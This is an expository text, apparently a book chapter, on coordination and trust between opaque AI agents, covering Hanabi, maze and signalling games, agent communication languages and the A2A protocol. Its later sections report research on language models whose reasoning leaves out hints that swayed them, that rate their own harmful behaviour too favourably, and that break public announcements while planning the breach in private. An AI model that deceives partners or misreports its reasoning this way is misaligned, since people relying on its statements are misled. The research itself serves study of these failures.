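The four methods have almost the same scores in the middle column, but their cross-play scores differ by up to nearly 20 points. Even cross-play was an easy test of working with strangers, because the agents in each test had learned by the same method and differed only in their random seeds or network sizes. One self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it to mean "play the second card".

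Shuffling colours removes conventions that depend on a particular colour, but not all arbitrary ones. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling doesn't remove this convention, and a new partner couldn't guess it. Card prediction probably helped so much because it pushed agents away from such conventions and towards using hints literally.

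Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The sample was small, but the other-play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and worse in only three. Later methods have raised cross-play scores in Hanabi above 24, according to Hayler and colleagues, so the problem is close to solved for agents trained specifically for this game by the same method.

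### Language models in conversation

Unlike the Hanabi agents, language models from different companies all know English, so they can discuss what to do if the task allows it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. Two models were given the same six-by-six maze, with a different half of the cells hidden from each. They had to agree on every move toward the goal through conversation, in any format they chose. The score was the share of the distance to the goal that they covered, so 1 meant they had reached it.

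Davidson and colleagues first tested 32 models alone. With the whole maze in view, about half of them were nearly perfect. About a third of the models did clearly worse when given the maze as two incomplete maps. The researchers then paired each model with a copy of itself, giving each copy one of the maps, and virtually all the models did worse than they had alone. The copies had the same code and training but still had to establish with each other what their words meant.

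A small misunderstanding can make cooperation fail. In one case, two copies of Grok 3 were discussing cells by their coordinates, but one put the row first and the other thought the column came first. The misunderstanding was not obvious initially because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order.

In mixed pairs, the score depended on which model went first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system, gave its estimate of the start location and asked for the missing cells. When it went second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 improved the result substantially, even when a second copy of the weaker model then replaced it. Some pairs, including GPT-4.1 mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did worse than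 either model did when paired with a copy of itself.

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well solve the same mazes together. It should still hold that an agent able to do a task alone can't necessarily do it with a partner, and that a few sentences settling the terms at the start help more than repairs later.

### Language models that cannot confer

Hayler and colleagues tested more recent models in games that leave no room for such an opening message. In one of them, Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10, and Bob can also decline to guess for 0.5. Alice has these choices:

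- She can end the game at once, which earns 1.
- She can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, at no cost.
- She can remove the wall for 5, after which Bob sees the animal and earns 10.

If Alice and Bob have agreed whether the light means a cat or a dog, they score 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob has an even chance of reading the light correctly, so guessing scores 0 on average. Removing the wall, like choosing the 0.9 lever, is the option that works with any sensible partner, and it scores 5.

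Five models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2) each wrote six programs for playing both roles. Their instructions explained that the programs would play with independently written partners and told them to aim for a high score in those games. Hayler and colleagues then tested the programs in Cat & Dog and in a small card game, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, which offers two equally good conventions worth 10 and a safe choice worth 8. For each game, the table also gives results for models that received some shared advice as well:

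| Game | Shared advice? | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat & Dog | No | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Cat & Dog | Yes | 5.50 | 4.55 | 4.46 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | No | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Yes | 8.80 | 7.47 | 7.10 |

In Cat & Dog without advice, programs from different developers did worse than if Alice had ended every game at once. The developers knew that removing the wall was safe but disliked paying for it, and persuaded themselves that their own way of signaling with the light was the natural one. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so they paired "cat" with "on". Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, so they paired "cat" with "off". The alphabetical order of the animals also depends on the language of the instructions, because in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

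Even two programs by the same model could clash. Pairs of programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. Gemini 3 Pro's programs always scored 10 with each other because it chose the same code every time.

Focal points can also help, as in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the models independently found the same alphabetical rule, matching the first action with the first card, and earned 9.53 where caution would have earned 8. Whether a label helps depends on how many ways it can be read, and an agent can't judge that by how natural its own reading feels. In a third game, the models chose between a lever that paid 1.01 and one that paid slightly less but carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice would work if the partner made the same one.

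The shared advice, a short text given to the models, was to avoid any signal or division of roles that they could swap for an equally good one. This is the idea of other-play in plain English. The advice worked in Cat & Dog but did harm in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the arbitrary convention happened to be common. It also made models too cautious when they had time to learn. In a ten-round version of Cat & Dog, two copies of GPT-5.2 that chose their moves directly, without writing a program, earned 82.7 on average by forming a convention during play. With the advice, they played safe in every round and earned 50.

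More capable models have not reliably avoided the problem. When Claude Opus 5 played Alice directly, it removed the wall in none of 100 trials with little reasoning and in 74 percent with a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 11 percent of trials even with a lot of reasoning, compared with about 75 percent for the older GPT-5.2. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned on the light whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

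Better instructions may help in larger tasks as well. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of language models in a survival game. At the hardest level, Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.7 percent on the benchmark's measure of coordination when it had the full rules of the game, and 8.8 percent when it also received rules about coordinating and cues during play. But any shared instructions require developers to agree on something before their agents meet, and black-box components were supposed to work together without such an agreement.

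### The coordinated attack

Even if two agents can read each other's code and exchange messages, they cannot settle everything when messages can get lost, as a classic problem in computer science shows. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

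The first general sends word to attack at dawn. He won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But the second general doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and if it didn't, the first will stay in camp. If the first general confirms that he received it, he has the same doubt about whether his own confirmation arrived.

No cleverer exchange avoids this. Suppose the generals follow fixed rules under which neither ever attacks alone, and neither attacks if no messenger gets through. Then:

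1. Imagine an exchange after which both attack, and consider the last message that arrived.
2. If the enemy had captured that messenger and any later ones, its sender would have seen exactly the same things, so he would still attack.
3. Since nobody ever attacks alone, the other general would have to attack too, without having received the message.
4. So both would attack with one message fewer. The same argument removes the next message, and so on, until both attack although no message has arrived, which the rules forbid.

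Rules that are perfectly safe therefore never lead to an attack. This holds even if the generals know each other's rules, because neither knows which messages the other has received. Each message that arrives adds one layer of knowledge: the second general knows the plan, then the first knows that the second knows it, then the second knows that the first knows this. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so no finite number of unreliable messages can produce it.

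Although the result rules out certainty, the generals can still have good odds of attacking together. The first general could send three messengers, each with an independent 10 percent risk of capture, and then attack regardless. If the second attacks when at least one messenger arrives, the first attacks alone only one time in a thousand. If they had agreed to attack at dawn before they parted, they would have needed no messengers. The two purchasing programs can also reduce the loss from acting alone. If each places an order that it can cancel within a week, a program that hears nothing from its partner can cancel in time.

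## Published interfaces between agents

Agents that have not yet met can rely on a shared agreement if developers publish a protocol that specifies which messages agents may exchange, their format and what each one means. The developer of a purchasing agent then has to learn the protocol, but can ignore the code, goals and internal encoding of the agents it communicates with.

A protocol is a weak basis for trust if outsiders can't tell whether an agent is following it. The best-known early languages for agents had this problem because they defined messages by the sender's internal state.

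### Messages defined by what the sender believes

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Chopra and Singh (2011), in *Agent Communication*, explain that KQML's designers gave every agent a knowledge base, a store of statements that the agent holds to be true. An agent may send a "tell" message only for a statement in its own knowledge base, and the receiver then adds that statement to the receiver's knowledge base.

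The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body of companies and universities, made the definitions more exact in its language, FIPA-ACL. In the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines what it means for agent *i* to inform agent *j* of a statement φ:

Precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Intended effect: B_j φ

B_i φ means that the sender, *i*, believes φ. Bif_j φ means that the receiver, *j*, already believes either that φ is true or that it is false, and Uif_j φ means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the sender must believe the statement, must not think that the receiver already has a view on it, and intends the receiver to believe it. Whether the receiver does so depends on how much it trusts the sender.

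FIPA built other messages out of this one. In one example, agent *i* asks agent *j* to deliver a box, and *j* agrees but gives the job low priority. By definition, "agree" informs the other agent that the sender intends to do the action once a stated condition holds, so it reports an intention without creating a duty. According to a footnote in the standard, an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but these cases are out of scope.

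### Why outsiders cannot check such a definition

Suppose a merchant's agent informs a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, and it doesn't. Chopra and Singh point out that the merchant may have believed the statement, lied, or been unsure and said it to close the deal. The agent followed the FIPA definition only in the first case, but the customer sees the same message and the same missing shipment in all three.

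Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge both raised this objection in the late 1990s. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, argued that definitions based on belief and intention don't suit agents of different designs, because there is no uniform way to determine what such agents believe. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, framed the objection as the problem of testing whether a given program respects a language's definitions whenever it sends a message. He wrote that nobody could do this for FIPA's language because nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's kind of beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program.

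He proposed to replace belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program. Program *i* knows φ in the present state if φ is true in every possible state where *i* has the same memory and is at the same position in its code. For example, suppose a courier's program sets a variable to 1 only while a van is free. When the variable is 1, a van is free in every possible state that matches the program's memory and position, so the program knows that a van is free. If it then informs a customer of this, it has followed the rule.

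This makes "the sender knows φ" precise enough to prove, but the proof starts from the program's code. The courier and an auditor with access to the code can carry it out, while a customer who sees only messages still cannot.

In practice, developers worked without the formal definitions. According to Chopra and Singh, KQML users often sent almost every message as a "tell" and encoded the real meaning in the content in their own ways, so agents from different teams could hardly communicate. They add that FIPA's standard message sequences were useful, but that no multi-agent system ever used its formal definitions.

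### Messages defined by public commitments

The alternative is to define a message by what it commits the sender to in public. Chopra and Singh write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result): the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition comes true. Suppose a courier offers to deliver a shop's parcel by Wednesday for $12:

C(courier, shop, $12 paid, parcel delivered by Wednesday)

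The commitment then goes through these steps:

1. Offer. The courier's agent sends an offer, and under the protocol's published definitions this creates the commitment, whatever the agent believes or intends. If the shop rejects the offer, it releases the courier.
2. Acceptance. The shop's acceptance creates a commitment in the other direction, to pay $12 if the parcel arrives. Both commitments are still conditional, so if the shop doesn't pay and the courier doesn't deliver, neither has broken its word. Designers who want to prevent this standoff have to make one side go first.
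3. Payment. The shop pays, which fulfils its own commitment. The courier's condition now holds, so it owes the delivery outright.
4. Fulfilment or breach. If the parcel arrives by Wednesday, the commitment ends. If Wednesday passes without it, the courier is in breach, however sincere it was.
5. Remedy. The courier may have made a second commitment to refund the $12 if it breaks the first. If it breaks that one too, the shop has to turn to the institution around them, such as a marketplace that can suspend the courier's account, or a court.

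Defining commitments lets two parties agree that the courier's program owes a refund even if they disagree about why it acted as it did. It also leaves agents more freedom than a fixed order of messages would. If a protocol requires delivery before payment, a customer who pays early violates it even though nobody is harmed, whereas commitments allow early payment.

Designers still have to write a definition for each trade. As Chopra and Singh note, a shop's price quote is normally an offer to sell, whereas a stock quote only reports the price of the last transaction. A buyer that mistakes a stock quote for an offer will expect a sale that the other side never promised. But the message format can stay the same. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a library of messages by their effects on commitments while keeping the syntax compatible with FIPA's.

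Public commitments define what would count as a breach, but their weak point is the evidence that they have been met. In Chopra and Singh's example protocol, the merchant sends a "deliver" message to declare that the customer has the item, and the formal rules treat that declaration as true. A courier could then discharge its commitment by announcing a delivery that never happened. The shop needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the recipient's confirmation, just as the office program needed a camera above the printer.

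### The Agent2Agent protocol

Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. A competing protocol from IBM merged into it in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes companies using it in production.

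The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is written for independent, "potentially opaque" agents. The calling agent, or client, has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, the client gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through.

In a typical exchange, the client first fetches the agent card, a structured file at a standard location on the other agent's domain. The card lists the agent's name and provider, its skills, the addresses and protocol versions it supports, and how to authenticate. The client then sends a message made of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The server may answer directly with a message, or open a task and return the task's ID.

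From then on, the server reports the task's state. "Submitted" and "working" mean the client should wait. "Input required" and "auth required" mean the server needs information or authorisation to continue. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The client can request the state, keep a connection open for updates, or give the server an address for notifications. The server returns its results, such as a document or a record, as artifacts attached to the task.

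These definitions do not cover commitments or the beliefs that FIPA required. The protocol specifies how a server reports that a task is complete and what the client can do next, but not what the server's owner owes if the report is false. The parties must set that out in a contract or an extension to the protocol.

### What a card and its signature establish

A client can test some of the card's entries by calling the server. If it calls the listed address using the listed protocol version and gets a valid reply, both entries are correct. The client can also test whether the server accepts a certain kind of credential or sends updates. It can't confirm the provider's name or the agent's own version number this way, and the owner can change the program without updating that number.

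The skills an agent lists are also claims. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for the A2A protocol, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and describes them as behaviours at which the agent is "likely to succeed". To find out how likely, a client has to test the agent or rely on someone else's tests.

The client reads the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent, which makes the card a good target for an attack. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, someone who altered the card could redirect calls to another host, remove an authentication requirement or add capabilities that the agent lacks. A2A therefore lets the publisher sign the card. The publisher puts the card's contents into a standard form, so that the same contents always give the same bytes, then signs those bytes with a private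 key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changed the contents after signing.

The check shows that whoever holds the private key signed exactly this card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the client still has to decide whose keys to accept, where to get them and what to do when a publisher withdraws a key or card. A signature can also be valid when the card is inaccurate, for example when a courier signs an exaggerated description of its service. Since signing is optional, a client can't tell from a missing signature whether a card is trustworthy.

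When a client connects to a server over an encrypted web connection, authentication confirms that the client has reached the intended domain, and the client's credentials let the server identify the caller and decide what it may do. Neither check reveals which program handles the request, or whether the same program handled last week's.

### Booking a delivery

Suppose a shop's agent uses A2A to book a courier. The parcel must reach a customer by five o'clock on Wednesday, and delivery can cost at most $12.

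| Step | What the shop's agent observes | What it cannot observe and has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the courier's card | A valid signature and a skill called "next-day delivery" | The courier can usually deliver the next day |
| Sends the addresses, deadline and price limit | The courier's server has accepted the request | The server reads the deadline in the same time zone and keeps the customer's address private |
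| Receives a task ID and the state "working" | The state and the time of the update | Something is in fact working on the booking |
| Receives "input required" and a request for the door code | The question | The courier needs the code for this delivery |
| Receives "completed" and an artifact with a booking number and a price of $11 | A well-formed record within the price limit | The number stands for a real booking, with a van assigned to it |
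| Waits until Wednesday | The customer confirms that the parcel has arrived, or complains | The customer is telling the truth |

The agreed format specifies which string is the task ID and which state ends the task, so neither side has to search as the office program did with its unknown printer. But "completed" is a status message from the server, so it doesn't give the shop what Goldreich and colleagues call safe sensing. The shop finds out on Wednesday whether the task was done, from a source outside the protocol.

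It is also unclear what "completed" refers to. The courier's program may report it once the booking exists, while the shop's developer may take it to mean that the parcel has arrived. If the shop releases the payment on "completed", it may then pay before the parcel arrives, even though both programs follow the protocol. The two developers must agree on the meaning, or the card's description of the skill must define it.

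The connection can also fail after the shop's agent has sent its request, so that the agent can't tell whether the courier has a booking. If it sends the request again, two vans might come. Each A2A message has an ID that lets a server recognise a repeat, but the specification doesn't require the server to check it. The shop therefore also relies on the courier's developer having added that check, unless its agent can list its open tasks and look for the booking there.

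A client also can't rely on canceling a task, because the server may be unable to cancel it. FIPA's "cancel" was weaker, since it only informed the other agent that the sender no longer intended the action. Once the booking task is completed, the shop has to send a new request to undo the booking, and the courier may refuse.

### Failures of the interface and failures of the model

A delegated task can fail because the two agents can't read each other's messages or because they interpret them differently, which is an interface failure. It can also fail because an agent understood the request but did the work badly, which is a model failure if the agent runs on a language model. The client may see the same result in both cases, such as a late parcel, but an interface failure calls for better definitions, while bad work calls for a better agent.

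Protocol changes can cause interface failures. A comparison by the Agentic AI Foundation shows that between versions 0.3 and 1.0, the card's single address became a list of interfaces, the operation "message/send" became "SendMessage", and the state "completed" became "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". An old client waiting for "completed" could wait forever, even though the server has finished. Clients are supposed to include the protocol version in each request, and a server treats a request without one as version 0.3. A 1.0 client that omits the version can therefore get an error even from a server that supports 1.0.

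The previous upgrade, to version 0.3, caused similar trouble. SolaceLabs warned in the release notes for *solace-agent-mesh 1.1.0*, a platform for connecting agents, that all agents would need the new release to communicate properly, because 0.3 was incompatible with earlier versions. Such notes describe what will break but give no failure rates.

Official toolkits reduce these failures by handling the message formats for the developer. Toolkits exist for six programming languages, which makes 36 combinations of client and server to test, including same-language pairs. The Java toolkit went through seven pre-releases in six months before its 1.0 version, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*. If all 36 combinations pass, a Python agent can delegate work to a Java agent and read the result, but the result can still be wrong, such as a correctly formatted booking for the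 wrong day.

Experiments can separate a model's own failures from failures of collaboration by keeping the model the same and changing whom it works with. In the 2025 maze study by Davidson and colleagues, a model working alone did worse with two incomplete maps. That failure was the model's own, because it had no partner to misunderstand. Two copies of the model holding one map each did worse still. They had the same abilities as the single model, so the further loss came from having to work through conversation.

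The interface caused some of that loss. A message format with separate "row" and "column" fields would have prevented the confusion over coordinates between the two copies of Grok 3.

The 2026 experiments by Hayler and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many failures came from pairing programs written by different models. In the narrow tunnel, some games failed even when one program ran both agents, so a mismatch can't explain those failures. The failure rate was 10 percentage points higher when the programs came from different models, and the mismatch accounts for about that much. In the Cat & Dog game without advice, nearly every program could play well with itself, so almost all of the loss with other models' programs came from not having agreed on what the light meant.

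None of these agents used a published protocol for the task, so the experiments show how much can go wrong without one, but not whether A2A would recover the loss. A2A standardises task IDs and states but not the shape of structured data, so two developers can still disagree about rows and columns inside a valid message. To agree, they also need a shared definition of the data for their trade.

### The case for and against opacity

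Companies have good reasons to let other agents see only an agent's published interface. A courier company's agent, for example, may contain prices negotiated with drivers, customers' addresses and instructions that took months to refine, all of which a competitor could use. Secrecy also helps with security, because an attacker who can read an agent's instructions and list of tools can more easily find a message that exploits them. It protects the agent only partly, since an attacker can still try many messages and study the replies.

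Opacity also lets owners replace an agent's internals. If the shop's agent relies only on the protocol, the courier can switch to a new model without asking the shop, and the shop can switch to another courier that follows the same protocol. Chopra and Singh regard this freedom as the main engineering benefit of protocols. If clients could see inside an agent, some would come to depend on its details, and every later change might break their programs.

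But the courier's freedom to change its program without asking also creates a risk for the shop. The new model may be worse at reading addresses, even though the card, the signature and the format of every message stay the same. As with the components that a composer tests from outside, a small decline can go unnoticed for a long time. Requiring the courier to announce changes would help, and it would not have to reveal what it had changed.

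Faults are hardest to diagnose when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the shop's request passes through four agents in a row, each of which does its part correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then succeeds 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the time. Almost one delivery in five goes wrong, and the shop sees the same "failed" state or late parcel whichever agent was at fault. It can replace the first agent to see whether deliveries improve, but it can't replace the other three and may not know that they exist.

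Liability depends on how much has to be proved. If the courier made a clear public commitment, the shop only has to show that it paid and that the parcel didn't arrive. It doesn't need to inspect the courier's code. The courier then has to recover the money from whichever subcontractor failed, which is reasonable because the courier chose its subcontractors. Evidence of whether the courier was careless or lied is in its internal records, and Chopra and Singh note that an audit of a merchant's databases is possible in some legal disputes but far from normal in business. The protocol doesn't require servers to sign their task results, so if the two sides' logs differ, a valid signature on a card doesn't show which log is right.

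Much of this conflict disappears if different parties see different information. The shop's agent can work with the boundary alone, while the courier keeps detailed logs and agrees in the contract to show them to an independent auditor after a serious failure. The courier can then keep its secrets from competitors and replace its program freely, as long as it records which version handled each task. But this arrangement costs money, and a shop that books an unknown courier for a single $12 delivery is unlikely to have such a contract.

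## Explanations that cannot be checked

If both agents run on language models, a shop that can't see the courier's logs can still have its agent question the courier's agent. The courier's agent may reply in fluent English that it has assigned a van, chose the morning round because the address is on the way, and will report any delay. Humphrys's components couldn't reply this way because they sent only an action and perhaps a number.

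The reply can be wrong because the courier gains from a false answer, or because its agent has no accurate information about how it reaches its own decisions. These failures need different remedies. A reward for honesty removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't give the agent the information it lacks.

### When an announcement is credible

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that economists are wrong when they assume that such talk leads to efficient outcomes, and also when they assume that it is never credible. Its credibility depends largely on what the speaker would gain if the listener believed a false message.

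Suppose Row announces A in a coordination game where matching on A gives each player 2 and matching on B gives each player 1. If Column believes this and plays A, Row does best by playing A too, so the announcement is self-committing. It is also self-signalling, meaning that Row wants Column to believe it only if it is true. If Row intended to play B, it would want Column to play B too and would announce B. Column can therefore trust the announcement without knowing anything about Row's code, provided Column knows Row's payoffs and the two share a language.

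An agent may have good reason to follow through on an announcement if it is believed, yet the announcement may not reveal what the agent intends. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses a stag hunt in which two players earn 5 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they differ, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter nothing. Announcing "stag" is self-committing, because a player whose partner believes it does best by hunting stag. But it is not self-signalling, because a player who has already decided to hunt hare would also announce "stag" to earn 3 instead of 1.

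*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) reports that Joseph Farrell thought players should believe a self-committing announcement, while Robert Aumann argued that the announcement must also be self-signalling to guarantee coordination. Aumann's stricter test suits black boxes better, because the listener can't see whether the speaker chose its action before it spoke.

If both players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma care only about their own payoffs, a promise to cooperate doesn't change what either player does. The promise isn't self-committing, because defecting still gives the player who made it a higher payoff. It isn't self-signalling either, because that player gains from its partner's cooperation whatever it intends to do itself.

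Many games lie between these extremes. Suppose two agents must agree on a data format, and each prefers its own. If they agree, the agent whose format they use gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise, both get nothing. When neither has a special role and they can't talk, in equilibrium each insists on its own format 75 percent of the time, and they agree 37.5 percent of the time. Now suppose each first announces which format it will use, and both follow the announcements if they match and play as before if they don't. In equilibrium, each announces its own format 90 percent of the time, and agreement rises only to about 49 percent. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that talk helps in games of this kind but can't achieve complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict.

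### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something that the listener needs to know but would like the listener to act on a somewhat different figure. In the standard example, the speaker learns a number *m*, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and sends a message. The listener then chooses an action *y*. Their payoffs are:

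Listener: −(y − m)²

Speaker: −(y − m − b)²

The listener wants *y* to equal *m*, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a bias *b*. For example, a courier may know that a job will take *m* × 15 hours and want the shop to allow 45 minutes more, which makes *b* 1/20. If the shop believed the courier's exact figures, the courier would add 45 minutes to each. The shop would learn to subtract the extra time, the courier would add more, and the figures would never stabilize.

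Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains *m*. The intervals in this example follow from what the speaker prefers at their borders:

1. If a message tells the listener that *m* lies in a certain interval, the listener's best action is the midpoint.
2. At the border a_i between two intervals, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages. Its ideal action, a_i + b, is therefore halfway between the two midpoints.
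3. This gives a_{i+1} − a_i = (a_i − a_{i−1}) + 4b, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it.
4. If the shortest interval has length a_1, then *N* intervals fill the range when N a_1 + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since a_1 must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1.

With *b* at 1/20, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four. It must be below 1, so the speaker can send at most three distinguishable messages, with cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. The courier can say "short" for jobs under 2 hours, "medium" for 2 to 7 hours and "long" for the rest, and the shop then allows 1, 4.5 or 11 hours. With a bias of 1/4 or more, not even two intervals are possible, so no message is informative.

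Three vague words still help the shop, reducing its typical error (root mean squared error) from about 4.3 hours to 1.9. The remaining vagueness also hurts the courier, because its average loss is the shop's average loss plus *b*². The courier would do better if it could commit to telling the exact truth.

To interpret the courier's messages correctly, the shop has to know the courier's bias, which is hidden along with the rest of a black box's goals. The shop and the courier also need the same expectations about how the messages will be used. There is always another equilibrium in which the shop ignores everything the courier says, so the courier has no reason to say anything informative.

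### Stated reasons and actual causes

In Crawford and Sobel's model the speaker knows the truth, but a language model that explains its answer may not. People have a similar problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

Researchers often test a model's explanations by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked again, adding that a Stanford professor favoured a different option. If the model switches to that option, researchers can check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

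*Lie to Me* (2026) applied such a test to 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 answers that a hint had swayed. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. With a second marking method, the average was 82.6 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which models acknowledged hints in only a minority of cases, so no single rate applies to language models in general.

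*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. The hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it, and that argument could then be a real cause of the answer. But an explanation that left out the hint would still omit something important for a listener who wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

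In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they help predict what a model does when the prompt changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function that returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. The calculation was the same, so the names had misled the model.

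They also gave another model three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity and asked it to predict the effects of such edits. None of the tools improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. Access to a program's internal activity may therefore add little to an explanation, at least with present tools. Training models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour helped, even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on, but training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results.

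### Models that predict themselves

The shop may care more about what the courier's agent will do tomorrow than about why it did something. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models from six laboratories behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, broke a company's policies or lied. They then asked each model to predict how often it would behave in these ways in different situations. They tested three of the models both with and without extra reasoning.

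A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track them at all:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
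| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Its answers seem to come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. They were also flattering, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points below those they estimated for a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar could train a model to predict a particular behaviour from its record, but the training also changed the behaviour.

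Other experiments are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from different families, even when those models were stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour.

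*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses models that researchers trained to make choices using random weights, such as how much price should count against quality. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5, while guesses by models without this training were almost unrelated to the actual weights. However, training may have stored facts about the models' preferences that they could later recall without being able to observe a decision as it happens.

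These results are compatible, because a model can describe itself badly and still do so better than another model can. Whether a model has privileged knowledge of itself matters to a theory of introspection, but the shop only needs to know how accurate the description is. Going by Blandfort and Pawar's figures, the shop would usually learn more from how similar agents have behaved than from interviewing this one.

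### Promises that language models make

An agent can also announce an action and then take a different one. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a series of one-shot games, telling each model what it and the other players had publicly announced. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. They did so 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 percent of the time when their gain would harm the group. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

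The models had not chosen these announcements, and their instructions were to maximise their own outcome. They may have treated the announcement as one more detail of a puzzle, so the rate is weak evidence about promises that agents choose to make.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the first of these problems. Groups of five agents played the same kinds of game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own announcement and then acted. When playing with copies of itself, Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another. Llama-4-Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had usually stated the deviation in their private plans, though these plans are also text and may not reveal what caused the action.

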